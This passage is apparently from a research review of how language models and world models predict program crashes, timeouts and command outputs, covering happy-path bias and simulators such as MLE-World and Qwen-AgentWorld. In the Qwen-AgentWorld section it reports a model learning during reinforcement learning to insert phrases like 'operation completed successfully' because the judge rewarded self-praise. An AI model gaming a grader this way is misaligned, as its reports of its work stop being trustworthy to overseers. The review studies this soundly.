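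Ko and colleagues also checked whether MLE-World was just recalling similar scripts. For each test script, they found the most similar training script for the same task and copied its recorded result. This gave the right class 41.1% of the time, compared with 86.4% for MLE-World.

### Why timeouts are harder to predict

A script that times out may contain no mistake. A line such as `epochs = 50`, which makes the script go through its training data 50 times, is harmless with a thousand small images but causes a timeout with a million large ones. Whether the script finishes also depends on the model's size, the processor's speed and the time limit. Ko and colleagues gave MLE-World the time limit and a data summary but no description of the hardware, so it had to learn typical speeds from the runs in its training data. The two larger models had not seen those runs, which may be why they recognised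 fewer than a quarter of the timeouts.

Prediction also has a theoretical limit. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If a checker could always decide this, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then loops forever if the checker outputs "stops" and stops if it outputs "loops forever". The checker would be wrong about this program either way, so it can't exist.

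A time limit makes the question easier because anyone can find out whether a program finishes within an hour by running it for an hour. However, no method is guaranteed to find the answer much faster for every program. Neither result rules out good predictions by language models for the programs that people actually write.

### Predicting whether a program will ever stop

*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2026) tested five models on 2,328 C programs from SV-COMP, an annual competition for software that checks programs. About two thirds of the programs stop on every input, and the rest run forever on at least one. The published rates imply that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both with reasoning on, each recognised about 98% of the programs that can run forever and wrongly flagged 2–3% of the others, so they showed almost no bias towards either answer. The models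 were much worse at proving their answers. When GPT-5 correctly predicted that a program could run forever, it described a valid infinite path only 41% of the time. *CWM* (Copet, Carbonneaux et al., 2025) used an easier set of Python programs and found that two open models reached about 94% accuracy with reasoning.

Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, drew on the same competition but found that models leaned strongly toward predicting success. They tested 14 models on five kinds of fault, with 100 programs for each kind. In one run through all the tests, the models missed 1,069 faults and gave 148 false alarms. When asked whether a program always stops, they missed 136 faults and gave 31 false alarms. Half the programs for each kind were faulty, so the counts of misses and false alarms are directly comparable and the best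 c is 0.

The next table covers six of the models on that question. The false-alarm column includes a few unreadable answers, so the true rates may be slightly lower.

| Model | Endless programs caught | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.0% | 1.0% | 3.88 | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.0% | 1.5% | 3.40 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0% | 2.0% | 3.09 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.5% | 5.5% | 2.80 | 0.20 |
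| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 53.0% | 1.0% | 2.40 | 1.13 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 97.5% | 19.0% | 2.84 | −0.54 |

Twelve of the 14 models showed happy-path bias in this test, leaning toward answering that the program stops. The exceptions were GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-OSS 120B, two open models from OpenAI. GPT-OSS 20B was about as good as Qwen3-32B at distinguishing programs that stop from programs that don't, but it leaned toward answering that a program doesn't stop, while Qwen3-32B leaned toward answering that it does.

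One of the missed programs shows how a model can see the problem and still predict success:

```c
while (x != 0) {
    x = x - 2;
}
```

Here x is an unsigned integer, a type that can't be negative. If x starts at 5, it goes to 3, then 1, and then wraps around to 4,294,967,295, the largest value the type can hold. That number is odd too, so x never reaches 0 and the loop never ends. Mistral Large 3, a 675-billion-parameter model, identified the wraparound but predicted that x would eventually reach 0.

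Part of the bias toward predicting success may come from misreading the question. Bayer and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 sort the wrong answers by cause. Claude attributed 66 of the 136 misses to confusing "can stop" with "always stops", where the model found an input on which the program stops and took that as enough. This mistake couldn't happen in a test that gives the model one specific input. Claude also attributed 23 of the 31 false alarms to misunderstanding the property. Excluding both groups leaves 70 misses and 8 false alarms, which still shows a clear bias toward predicting success.

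The happy-path bias was also larger for longer programs. On those with more than 100 lines, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 70% of the endless programs instead of 89%, and Mistral Large 3 caught 5% instead of 47.5%. Neither model gave any false alarms on these longer programs. The figures are uncertain because only about ten endless programs were this long, but the models showed much the same pattern on the other four kinds of fault. If a model can't follow a long program, it apparently tends to assume that nothing goes wrong.

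Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, which caught about 98% of the endless programs in one and 85% in the other. The set-ups differed in at least three ways. Only Sultan and colleagues switched on reasoning. They also warned the models that wrongly predicting that a program stops would lose the most points, whereas Bayer and colleagues' prompt asked them to "verify that this code would run correctly". The studies also used different selections of programs. Reasoning may not be the main factor, since switching it on for the small model Qwen3-8B only raised its catch rate from 78.5% to 82.5%. The warning about points could matter more, but neither study tested its effect separately.

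### Estimating how long a program will run

Most timeouts in machine-learning scripts probably come from long computations rather than endless loops, so a model needs to estimate running time to predict them. In *How Long Will My Language Model Run?*, Molakalapalli, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could do this by describing a job, including the hardware, the amount of data and the settings, and asking how long it would take.

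Two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-OSS-120B, underestimated the time needed for text generation by 99% and 90% on average. On 121 training jobs, their average errors were 505% and 238%. An underestimate can't be off by more than 100%, so these averages must include some very large overestimates. The text generation results alone would suggest happy-path bias, but together the results seem to show a lack of skill at predicting running times rather than a consistent bias toward short ones.

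Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, had an average error of 27% on the training jobs, and 93% of its estimates were within a factor of two. This was slightly better than a simple statistical model fitted to 465 earlier jobs, which had an average error of 31%. Such estimates would be good enough to predict most timeouts. If the limit is one hour, an error of up to a factor of two can change the prediction only for jobs that take between 30 minutes and two hours. Current frontier models might therefore do far better on timeouts than the two larger models that Ko and colleagues tested. This is uncertain because Claude received a tidy list of settings, which it would have to extract from a script in practice.

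Agents tend to be pessimistic about how long their own work will take. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked agents running on recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, how long a task would take them, and most of the forecasts were too high. People usually underestimate how long they will need. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, points out that a model's working time depends on things its prompt doesn't contain, such as the hardware and network delays.

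Models seem better at predicting how running times compare than at predicting the times themselves. In *Detecting Soft Errors in Parallel Software with LLM-tuned Instruction Duplication* (2026), a model was given programs' running times on 1, 2 and 4 processor threads and had to predict the times for 8 and 16. It got most of the times wrong but consistently predicted the right trend from 8 to 16 threads. An agent that has seen one version of a script run may therefore be able to predict that the next version will be slower, even if it can't predict by how much.

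### Running a script only when the prediction is unsure

Because MLE-World is sometimes wrong, Ko and colleagues added a confidence gate, a rule for when to trust a prediction and when to run the script. At each step, the agent writes several candidate scripts, MLE-World predicts their results, and the agent picks one script or combines several into a new one. If the probability MLE-World gave to its predicted class is below a threshold, the agent runs the script. Otherwise, the agent continues as if the predicted output were real.

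The threshold is 0.50 for predicted successes and either 0.56 or 0.83 for predicted failures, depending on how the agent picks its candidates. If MLE-World predicts a clean run with a probability of 0.70, the agent skips the run and treats the script as working. If it predicts a ValueError with the same probability and the threshold is 0.83, the agent runs the script.

The gate accepts predicted successes more readily than predicted failures because they take longer to run. Scripts that MLE-World expected to succeed took a median of 115 seconds, while those it expected to fail took 3 seconds and usually returned a real error message that helped with debugging. A threshold of 0.50 lets through nearly every predicted success, so some failures go unnoticed for a while. To limit the damage, the agent always runs a script whose predicted score would be a new best. This prevents it from submitting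 a result that was only predicted, though it can still build on a script that doesn't work.

By contrast, the agent never runs scripts that it predicts will time out. This avoids the failures that take the longest, but the agent never discovers its false alarms and loses the results of scripts that would have finished just in time. Ko and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

They tested the gate with five ways of picking candidates, in trials of up to 12 hours. The gate cut the time spent running scripts by 30–40%, from 7.8–8.9 hours per trial to 4.8–6.2. The share of human competitors the agent beat changed by −0.9 to +4.7 percentage points, and most of these changes were small enough to be due to chance.

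Skipping runs at random would also save time, so Ko and colleagues compared the gate with a coin toss in eight-hour trials with one of the five methods. The agent did equally well with both, but it spent 4.5 hours running scripts with the gate and 5.5 with the coin toss. MLE-World's confidence therefore helps identify which runs to skip, although much of the saving comes from running fewer scripts. A related system, DSWorld (2026), simulates single steps of a data analysis and, as Ko and colleagues describe it, decides when to simulate a step based on how much computation the step requires. Their own gate relies mainly on confidence, so it also catches steps that require little computation but have unreliable predictions.

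### Tasks that MLE-World had not seen

All of these results come from the 17 tasks in the training data. The test scripts were new, but MLE-World had already been trained on thousands of runs that used the same data files. Ko and colleagues therefore also tested it on 300 scripts from three tasks left out of training.

| | MLE-World, familiar tasks | MLE-World, new tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, new tasks |
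|---|---|---|---|
| Right exception class | 86.4% | 60.3% | 63.7% |
| Right terminal output | 77.9% | 53.3% | 42.1% |

Predicted terminal output counted as correct if another language model judged that it matched the real output in substance. For a crash, the prediction had to point to the same repair. On the new tasks, MLE-World was still better than DeepSeek at describing what would happen, despite being a small model. But it was no longer better at naming the exception class or recognising that no exception would occur. Much of its advantage on the familiar tasks seems to have come from experience with those tasks.

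Ko and colleagues give no separate figures for clean runs, crashes and timeouts on the new tasks, so it is unclear whether the extra errors were mostly misses or false alarms. This matters for the gate because they chose its thresholds on familiar tasks. If MLE-World is wrong more often on a new task but its confidence does not fall, an agent would skip runs it should have made.

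## Why a model may expect success

GPT-5.2 missed most crashes when the prompt asked only for a value, and 12 of 14 models leaned toward answering that a program stops. Other models and prompts produced a lean toward failure, so any explanation of happy-path bias has to allow for a lean that changes with the question. Four possible causes are the scarcity of failures in written tests, attention to what the author meant, training on successful demonstrations, and rewards for answers in the requested format. Several could be at work in the same model. (An agent that picks the best-looking of several simulated plans adds optimism of a different kind, which the next section covers.)

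### Most tests check that code works

A language model first learns to continue text, so its predictions about code depend on what people usually write after similar code. Tutorials, documentation and tests mostly show a call next to the value it returns. A model trained on them could learn to predict a returned value regardless of what the code would do when run.

Zhang and colleagues argue that language models see few tests for exceptions in training, although they did not examine any model's training data. For exLong, a model that writes such tests, they collected 111,230 tests from 562 open-source Java projects. Only 12,574 of them, or 11%, checked that the code throws an exception when it should. They chose projects with at least one such test, so the share across all Java projects is probably lower.

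They also asked GPT-3.5 to write tests that trigger particular exceptions. It succeeded for 48% of the exceptions when the prompt included the name of the developer's own test, and for 32% when it didn't. Such names often state what causes the exception, as in `should_fail_if_time_provider_is_null`. GPT-3.5 was evidently weak at working out what makes code fail. The scarcity of examples could explain this lack of skill, but a lack of skill doesn't show that the model leans toward expecting success.

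Models also leave out checks when they write code. Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-Generated Code*, gave 230 Java tasks to four small open models and compared the results with developers' code for the same tasks. The developers' code had about 2.0 to 2.1 conditions (such as `x > 5`) on average, and the models' code had 1.4 to 1.8. By the researchers' index, 43% of the models' code was less robust than the developers' and 14% was more robust. Over 90% of the problems they found were missing checks.

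The index is cruder than its name suggests. If S is the number of the model's conditions that also appear in the developer's version, E is the number that don't, and N is the number in the developer's version, then

index = (S + E) / N − 1

S + E is the number of conditions in the model's code, so that code counts as less robust whenever it has fewer conditions than the developer's, even if the missing condition only controlled a loop. The models used try-catch blocks, which handle exceptions, about as rarely as the developers did (in 1–3% of cases).

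Neither study measures prediction, and a model that forgets to check for an empty list might still predict correctly that an empty list will crash the program. In fact, "if" was among the model's three most likely continuations in 69% of the places where a check was missing. Li and colleagues had the models always write the most likely continuation, so a check with a probability of 40% would never appear if something else had 50%.

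The same rule could make a model miss crashes when it predicts how a program will run. A model that gives a crash a 40% chance will answer "clean" every time if it reports only the more likely outcome. This is a bias if the model learned its probabilities from text in which failures are rarer than in the programs it has to judge, but not if 40% is the right probability.

The main problem with this explanation is that training text also contains many failures. People often post code on forums because it doesn't work, and bug reports quote error messages in full. Exceptions are common in working software too. In *Exceptional Behaviors*, Hora (2026) ran the test suites of 25 Python systems and recorded the exceptions raised inside them, including those that never reached a test. Of the 5,372 methods that ran, 21.4% raised exceptions, typically in about one call in ten. However, the code and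 its tests don't record these exceptions, so Hora's result doesn't show that failures are common in training text.

A training experiment could test whether the scarcity of failures causes the lean towards predicting success. Researchers could train two copies of a small model on the same 10,000 crashes, adding 10,000 clean runs for the first copy and 190,000 for the second. Both copies would get the same practice at recognising crashes. If scarcity causes the lean, the second copy should have a clearly higher c on the same test, with much the same d′.

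### Predicting what the author meant

A function named `average` almost certainly exists to return an average. A model could predict its result from the name and the general shape of the code without tracing each step. Programmers rarely intend their programs to crash, so a model that predicts this way would nearly always expect the program to finish normally.

Early evidence came from *The Counterfeit Conundrum* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2024), which collected "counterfeit" programs, plausible but incorrect code written by language models. One program is supposed to report whether any two strings in a list have the same length, but it compares each string with itself, so it returns True for every non-empty list. For "a", "bb" and "ccc", it returns True when the correct answer is False.

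In one study, models predicted a program's output from its code and an input, without the description of the task. On inputs where the program went wrong, Code Llama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 often gave the output of a correct program, sometimes more often than the real output. GPT-4 made this mistake less often. Chance explains some of these answers, since when a True-or-False function returns the wrong value, any wrong guess matches the intended answer. One of the three sets of programs excluded crashes and timeouts. The study therefore shows that models' predictions followed the program's intended purpose, but not that this made them miss crashes.

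Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, tested the influence of familiar meanings more directly. Like Marinov and colleagues, they gave models the formal rules of a small language, but they asked for the final values of the variables. One version swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, such as + and −, and another replaced the familiar symbols with ones from an ancient Caucasian script. A model needs the rules to answer correctly in both versions, but only the swapped meanings conflict with what it has learned.

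The table shows the share of right answers with one of the two rule formats in the study.

| Model and programs | Usual symbols | New symbols | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, short programs | 100% | 84% | 41% |
| QwQ 32B, short programs | 98% | 82% | 71% |
| GPT-5-mini, short programs | 99% | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, short programs | 100% | 94% | 97% |
| GPT-5-mini, very long programs | 51% | 23% | 14% |
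| Gemini 2.5 Pro, very long programs | 69% | 49% | 26% |

Most models did worse with swapped meanings than with new symbols, so the familiar meanings were misleading them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was not misled on short programs (median 19 lines), but it was on randomly generated ones (median 794 lines). Bayer and colleagues similarly found that models missed more faults in longer programs. A model that loses track of the steps may instead predict what code of that kind usually does.

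The usual meaning of + differs from a programmer's purpose. Thimmaiah and colleagues replaced the variable names in their short programs with random strings, which removed most clues to that purpose. They also kept only programs that ran properly, so their results can't show whether models lean toward predicting success.

#### A leap-year program that never runs

For *PyMETA*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 48,646 Python submissions from learners on a programming course, including some that crashed. Models received the task, a reference solution and the learner's code, and had to name the first problem that running the code would reveal. "Logic error" meant that the program ran to the end but failed a test, so it was the wrong answer for a submission that crashed.

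One learner's program checks whether a year is a leap year. Its second line is

`if year % 400 == 0：`

The colon at the end is a full-width colon, used in Chinese text, and Python doesn't accept it. Python reads the whole file before running any of it, so it reports a SyntaxError without testing any year. One of the older models answered "logic error" and explained that the conditions were in the wrong order. The order is right, because the program checks for divisibility by 400, then by 100, then by 4. The model judged the logic of a program that could not start, although the prompt told it to look first for explicit errors such as syntax errors.

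Tang and colleagues report how often DeepSeek-V3, another older model, gave each answer for each kind of submission. It missed 13% of the SyntaxErrors, 79% of the IndexErrors and 87% of the KeyErrors. Weighting these rates by how common each error is in the full dataset gives an H of about 69% and an F of about 1%, which makes c about 0.9. Because crashes make up 29% of the submissions, a c of about 0.3 would maximise accuracy, so DeepSeek-V3 was more biased toward predicting a clean finish than it should have been.

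Newer models did this much less. The table shows how often models answered "logic error" when it was wrong, averaged over the 13 other possible outcomes.

| Older models | Wrong "logic error" answers | Newer models | Wrong "logic error" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.8% | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.9% |
| GPT-4o | 57.2% | Claude Opus 5 | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.5% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.8% |
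| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.6% | GPT-5.5 | 4.2% |

Three of the newer models finished training after PyMETA became public, so they may have seen its answers. GPT-5.5, the exception, had the lowest rate.

Some of the misses are better explained by missing information than by attention to purpose. In one task, learners had to print the fifth character of a string, and one of them wrote `param[5]`, which is the sixth. The program prints the wrong letter for "CircleCat" but crashes on a hidden test with the five-letter string "Happy". All four newer models answered "logic error", which is reasonable for someone who can't see the hidden test. Misses on SyntaxErrors can't be explained this way, because those errors are visible in the code. But the prompt also contained the task and a correct solution, which would draw any reader's attention to what the program was meant to do.

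A cleaner test would change only the names in a program. *When Names Disappear* (2025) describes a suitable method, which replaces names with neutral placeholders, unrelated medical terms or misleading descriptions without changing the program's behavior. The method still needs to be applied to matched failing and clean runs.

Disguising code also makes it harder to trace. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) reports lower accuracy on Java programs after changes that did not affect their output. If names only help models trace code, removing them should make models worse at predicting both crashes and returned values. If models miss crashes because they follow the names, removing them should make models better at catching crashes, but still worse at predicting returned values.

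### Learning from successful demonstrations

The demonstrations people record for training usually show tasks done properly. A model that learns the effects of actions from these recordings has few examples of failure, so it may predict success whatever the action is.

The clearest evidence comes from robotics, where world models generate video of what a robot's action would lead to. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MIRABENCH*, call the tendency to show success after a failing action "optimism bias". They describe its suspected cause as a product of two terms:

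p(video | scene, action) ∝ p_prior(video | scene) × p_residual(video | scene, action)

The first term is what usually happens in such a scene, and the second is what the particular action adds. Suppose nearly every training video ends well, so the scene makes success 50 times as likely as failure, and a weak grip favors failure by a factor of 5. Success is still 10 times as likely as failure, so the model shows the robot lifting the object.

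To test this, Yang and colleagues altered successful actions so that they should fail, for example by weakening the grip or releasing the object too early. They measured how often the generated video showed a failure, a rate that corresponds to H. Nine of the 12 models showed the failure less than half the time. Kling 3.0 Omni, a commercial video model, completed every task when the instructions were sound but showed only 36% of the failures. Automated judges scored the videos and agreed with human experts more than 85% of the time.

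A comparison between versions of DreamDojo, a world model, bears directly on training data. The model comes in two sizes, and each also has a version trained further on recordings of a humanoid robot that Yang and colleagues describe as success-only.

| Model | Tasks completed after sound actions | Failures shown after failing actions |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | 14% | 48.7% |
| DreamDojo 2B, further training | 92% | 23.1% |
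| DreamDojo 14B | 18% | 12.8% |
| DreamDojo 14B, further training | 92% | 12.8% |

The extra training on success-only robot data halved the share of failures that the small model showed, which fits the explanation. But before this training, the small model rarely completed a task even when the action was sound, so many of its failures may have had nothing to do with the action. The large model is stronger evidence against the explanation because it showed few failures before the extra training and just as few afterwards. The success-only robot data therefore can't be the source of its bias towards success. Its earlier training videos may also have shown mostly successes, but the comparison doesn't test whether they caused the bias.

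*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) comes closer to a controlled experiment. The researchers altered successful demonstrations and ran the altered actions in simulation or on a real robot to see which failed. They then trained existing world models on the results and ordinary demonstrations. In tests on a real robot arm, after training on successful demonstrations alone, 90% of the predictions for failing actions resembled success. Adding the altered actions to the training data reduced this to 33%.

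The kind of failure in the training data mattered as well as the number. With equal numbers of failures, the gap between the model's scores for successful and failing actions was 0.124 after training on altered demonstrations, but only 0.014 after training on newly collected failures. An altered demonstration is almost the same as a successful one except for the action, which probably makes it easier for a model to learn that the action matters.

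Two other robotics papers qualify these results. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) found that when the robot's grip fails, existing world models barely beat a predictor that shows an unchanging scene. Some of their errors may therefore occur because they predict contact poorly. Training on simulated failures improved the predictions. *WMPO* (2025) describes a world model that correctly predicted both successes and failures in most of its validation cases, so optimism is avoidable in video models.

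#### From video to text

The mechanism could work the same way in text, because a language world model also learns what follows an action from recorded examples. The size of the effect probably differs, because a failed grip may be only a few millimetres from a good one, while a failed command usually prints an explicit error message. Pretraining also exposes language models to accounts of many failures before they are trained on demonstrations, and they can reason through the steps before answering.

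Few studies of text-based world models test whether training only on successes makes a model expect success, because researchers usually keep failed attempts in the training data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, trained language world models on both successful and failed attempts by GPT-4o at household tasks, science experiments, text games and online shopping. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) also keeps failed attempts, because they show what a poor action leads to. Ko and colleagues trained MLE-World on more failures than successes. None of these projects compares its approach with training on successes alone.

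The closest comparison in *From Word to World* is between a world model trained on 4,000 attempts by GPT-4o in a simulated science laboratory and one trained on 1,000 attempts by each of four agents. Li and colleagues had other agents work inside each world model, then replayed their actions in the laboratory itself. GPT-4o-mini's replayed actions succeeded 0.49 times as often as its ordinary attempts with the first world model and 0.81 times as often with the second. The world model trained on one strong agent was thus less reliable for a weak agent, whose actions were rare in its training data.

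If anything, however, the narrow training made success too rare in the world model. The four agents whose data neither model had trained on completed an average of 37% of the tasks in the real environment, 26% inside the model trained on GPT-4o alone, and 43% inside the model trained on several agents. This is consistent with the robotics results, because GPT-4o completed only 35% of these tasks, so most of its attempts failed.

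A direct test would train three copies of a model on equal numbers of actions from the same logs. The first copy would train on all kinds of attempts, the second only on attempts that succeeded overall, and the third only on individual actions that worked. The second copy would still see some failures, because an agent often recovers from a failed command and finishes its task. If the bias depends on whether a model has seen failed actions, the third copy should overpredict success the most, and the second might hardly overpredict it at all.

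### Rewarding answers in the requested format

After a model learns to continue text, developers train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Someone who asks what a function returns usually wants a value. If raters or automated graders give higher scores to answers that contain one, a model could learn to give a plausible value even when the function would crash and return nothing.

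The evidence for this hypothesis is indirect. In the experiment by Spiess and colleagues, GPT-5.2 reported far more crashes once the prompt explained how to report them. The answer format also affected the recent models' answers in PyMETA. Tang and colleagues looked at 45 submissions in which experts had found errors but no logic error. The models never answered "logic error" when they could give only one label, but they added it for 47–58% of the submissions when they could give several.

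Neither result shows that rewards were responsible. The prompt that asked for several labels also told models to imagine the other errors fixed and then check the logic. Tang and colleagues note that they can't separate the effect of this instruction from that of the change in format. A model trained only to continue text might respond just as strongly to such cues.

There is also some evidence that models lean toward success even without training to follow instructions. Gu and colleagues found that Code Llama 34B tended to judge wrong programs correct, and they apparently used the version without such training for most of their tests, since they mention switching to the instruction-trained version for repairing programs. Rewards could also have the opposite effect, because a model rewarded for finding bugs may learn to report them too often. This would fit the results of Eslamloo and Roy,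 whose models called most repaired methods defective.

Developers of open models often release versions from before and after this training. Researchers could test both on the same failing and clean runs, once with a prompt that asks only for a value and once with a prompt that also allows an error. Both prompts would need worked examples, because the earlier version can't reliably follow instructions. If rewards for the requested format cause the bias toward predicting success, the later version should miss more crashes than the earlier one when the prompt asks only for a value, and the difference should shrink or disappear when the prompt allows an error. To check whether the reward itself is responsible, researchers could train two copies of the earlier version on the same questions and reward only one of them for answering that a function crashes.

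## Forecasting the result of an agent's next command

An agent in a terminal runs one command after another, and whether a command works often depends on the earlier ones. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes report.txt with a command that prints nothing useful. Many turns later, the agent runs `cat report.txt` to display the file's contents, and the terminal should return an error saying that the file doesn't exist. To predict that error, a model has to keep track of a change that the terminal's output never showed.

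A language world model can stand in for the terminal. At each turn it receives a description of the machine, the commands and outputs so far, and the new command:

predicted output = f(description, history, new command)

The model predicts the text that the terminal would show, without running the command. In a simulated session, this predicted output becomes part of the history. If the model wrongly shows an installation finishing, its later predictions are based on a history in which the software is installed, so one error can cause several more. Researchers use these simulators to train agents without running thousands of real machines, and an agent can consult one before running something, as AIDE did with MLE-World.

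### Qwen-AgentWorld

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), published in June by the team behind the Qwen models, covers terminals and six other kinds of environment, including web search and phone apps. For a terminal, the description can list the operating system, the installed software and the free disk space. One of the team's examples is the command

`curl -s localhost:3000 | python3 -m json.tool`

The command requests data from a web server on the same machine and passes the reply to a formatting tool. The model reasoned that Node.js was missing, so the server had never started and the request would fail. The `-s` option hides the failure message, so the tool would receive nothing and raise a JSONDecodeError. A model with happy-path bias would have predicted formatted data.

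The team trained the model in three stages, using more than 10 million recorded interactions. The first stage trained it to continue recorded sessions, and the second used 7,094 examples in which reasoning comes before the predicted output. The third was reinforcement learning, in which the model predicts outputs and training makes high-reward predictions more likely. This stage used 92,308 recorded sessions, 34,125 of them from terminals. Most of the reward came from another language model, which compared the predicted output with the real one.

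The team's benchmark similarly uses a judge model, GPT-5.2, to compare the predicted output with the real one and grade the prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality. The benchmark then converts the average to a score from 0 to 100. The judge requires an exact match where the command fully determines the output, but accepts any plausible value for details such as process numbers.

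| Model | Terminal score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.2 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397 billion parameters | 57.7 |
| The same base model without this training | 55.3 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 35 billion parameters | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.7 |
| The same base model without this training | 46.1 |

These scores combine commands that worked with commands that failed, so they can't show whether a simulator is biased toward predicting success. Suppose 10 of 100 commands fail. A simulator that scores 60 on every command and one that scores 64 on the successful commands and 24 on the failing ones both average 60. Calculating H and F would require recording, for each command, whether the real output showed a failure and whether the predicted output did.

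Two details of the training could have encouraged predictions of success. Agents often get stuck repeating a command that returns garbage and then an error, and the team skipped those turns when preparing the training data, which removed noise but also some failures. More directly, the model learned during reinforcement learning to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully" into its predicted output, because the judge gave higher scores to self-praising text. The team countered this by basing part of the reward on automatic checks and by giving no credit for such phrases where the output had to match exactly. This is clearer evidence that rewards can teach a model to predict success than the indirect evidence in the previous section. It would be happy-path bias if the phrases appeared after commands that failed.

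The simulator can also produce failures on request. One instruction describes a machine with 2 GB of free disk space and specifies that a large installation should download normally and then fail while unpacking. An agent can practise on failures like this, although a simulator that follows the instruction hasn't predicted the failure. In one experiment, training in the simulator raised a tool-using agent's score on the MCPMark benchmark from 21.5% to 24.6% without such instructions and to 33.8% with them. The instructions included errors and partly failed batches, but they also gave the simulator more detail about the environment, so the failures may account for only part of the gain.

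The team also checked whether learning to simulate environments improves an agent's predictions. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to predict outputs, then ran it as an agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult terminal tasks, and compared each explicit prediction in its reasoning with the real result. The share of correct predictions rose from 69.9% before training to 78.3% after, and the share of tasks solved rose from 33% to 40%.

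In one task, a mail server kept rejecting messages to a mailing list. The untrained version predicted that a new routing rule would fix this, and ran out of time trying variations of the rule. The trained version predicted that the server would reject the unknown address before checking the routing rule, so it added the address to the list of known recipients. In this case, training led the model to predict a failure it had previously missed, but the overall percentages again combine successes with failures.

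### Trace2Env

In October 2026, Long and colleagues published Trace2Env, a simulator they built without training a model. It is meant for systems that researchers can no longer run but for which they have recordings of past sessions. A language model reads the recordings and compiles a "worldbook" of possible actions, examples of real outputs, and general rules, with references to the recordings that support each rule. Failed actions are useful because if the same action worked in one session and failed in another, comparing the sessions may reveal a condition that the action requires.

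During a simulated session, a second model looks up the relevant parts of the worldbook and keeps a separate record of the current state, such as which files exist. For each action, it proposes an output and a list of changes to that state. Ordinary software checks the changes against the worldbook's rules before saving them. If the agent deleted report.txt, the record would show that the file is gone, so the model wouldn't have to infer this from a long transcript.

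The record is incomplete by design, so a file it doesn't mention may or may not exist. If an agent tries to read such a file, the model has to guess whether to show contents or an error. A bias toward success could easily enter here.

Long and colleagues tested Trace2Env on nine environments, including the terminal tasks from the Qwen team's benchmark. It scored higher than ordinary prompting on all five of the benchmark's measures, which have the limitation described earlier. In a test more relevant to happy-path bias, they let an agent act inside simulated text games and then replayed its actions in the real games, as Li and colleagues did for the world models in the previous section. The actions remained valid more often with Trace2Env than with ordinary prompting. An action that works in the simulator but not in the real game is a failure the simulator didn't predict, so a replay test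 can detect optimism that an average fidelity score would hide.

### Why the best-looking plan tends to disappoint

A simulator can mislead an agent about success even if its errors average zero. Suppose an agent is considering several plans to speed up a slow program, each of which would save 10 minutes. The simulator's prediction for each plan is equally likely to be 4 minutes too high or too low, so each prediction is right on average.

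Suppose the agent now compares two plans and chooses the one with the higher prediction. Both predictions are too low only a quarter of the time, so the chosen plan's prediction is 14 minutes three quarters of the time and 6 minutes otherwise. The average is 0.75 × 14 + 0.25 × 6 = 12 minutes. Adding more plans makes this worse, because at least one prediction is then more likely to be too high.

| Plans compared | Average predicted saving of the chosen plan | Average real saving |
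|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 2 | 12.0 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 3 | 13.0 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 10 | 14.0 minutes | 10 minutes |

If the plans really differed, choosing the one with the highest prediction would usually find a better plan, but the prediction for that plan would still tend to be too high.

Selection can even make an unbiased predictor look biased. Suppose half of an agent's candidate commands would fail, and its predictor has an H of 0.80 and an F of 0.20, so c is 0. At each of 1,600 steps the agent considers four unrelated candidates and runs one that the predictor expects to succeed. If the predictor expects all four to fail, which happens at 100 steps, the agent runs one of them anyway. On average, the commands that it runs turn out like this:

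| | The run failed | The run finished cleanly |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction: it fails | 80 | 20 |
| Prediction: it succeeds | 300 | 1,200 |

Choosing cut the failure rate from 50% to 24%. But calculating from these runs alone gives an H of 21% and an F of 1.6%, and so a c of about 1.5, a strong lean toward success. The predictor has no such lean, and one appears only because the agent never ran most of the commands that it expected to fail. A fair measurement needs results for commands that the agent ran regardless of the prediction, or for the rejected candidates too.

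### Predicted and realised gains in Diplomacy

Ni, Liu and colleagues measured this kind of optimism in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (October 2026). They used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write secret orders for their armies and fleets, then carry them out at the same time. Once all the orders are known, the rules fully determine the next board, so software can check any prediction of it.

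Their agent compared up to ten sets of orders in each movement round. A small language model, trained on recorded games, predicted the board after each set, and the agent chose the one with the best predicted board. When the model also received the other players' orders, the agent won more supply centres as it compared more options. With ten options, it did almost as well as an agent that used the real rules. When the model received only the agent's own orders, the predicted gain still grew with the number of options, but the realised gain did not.

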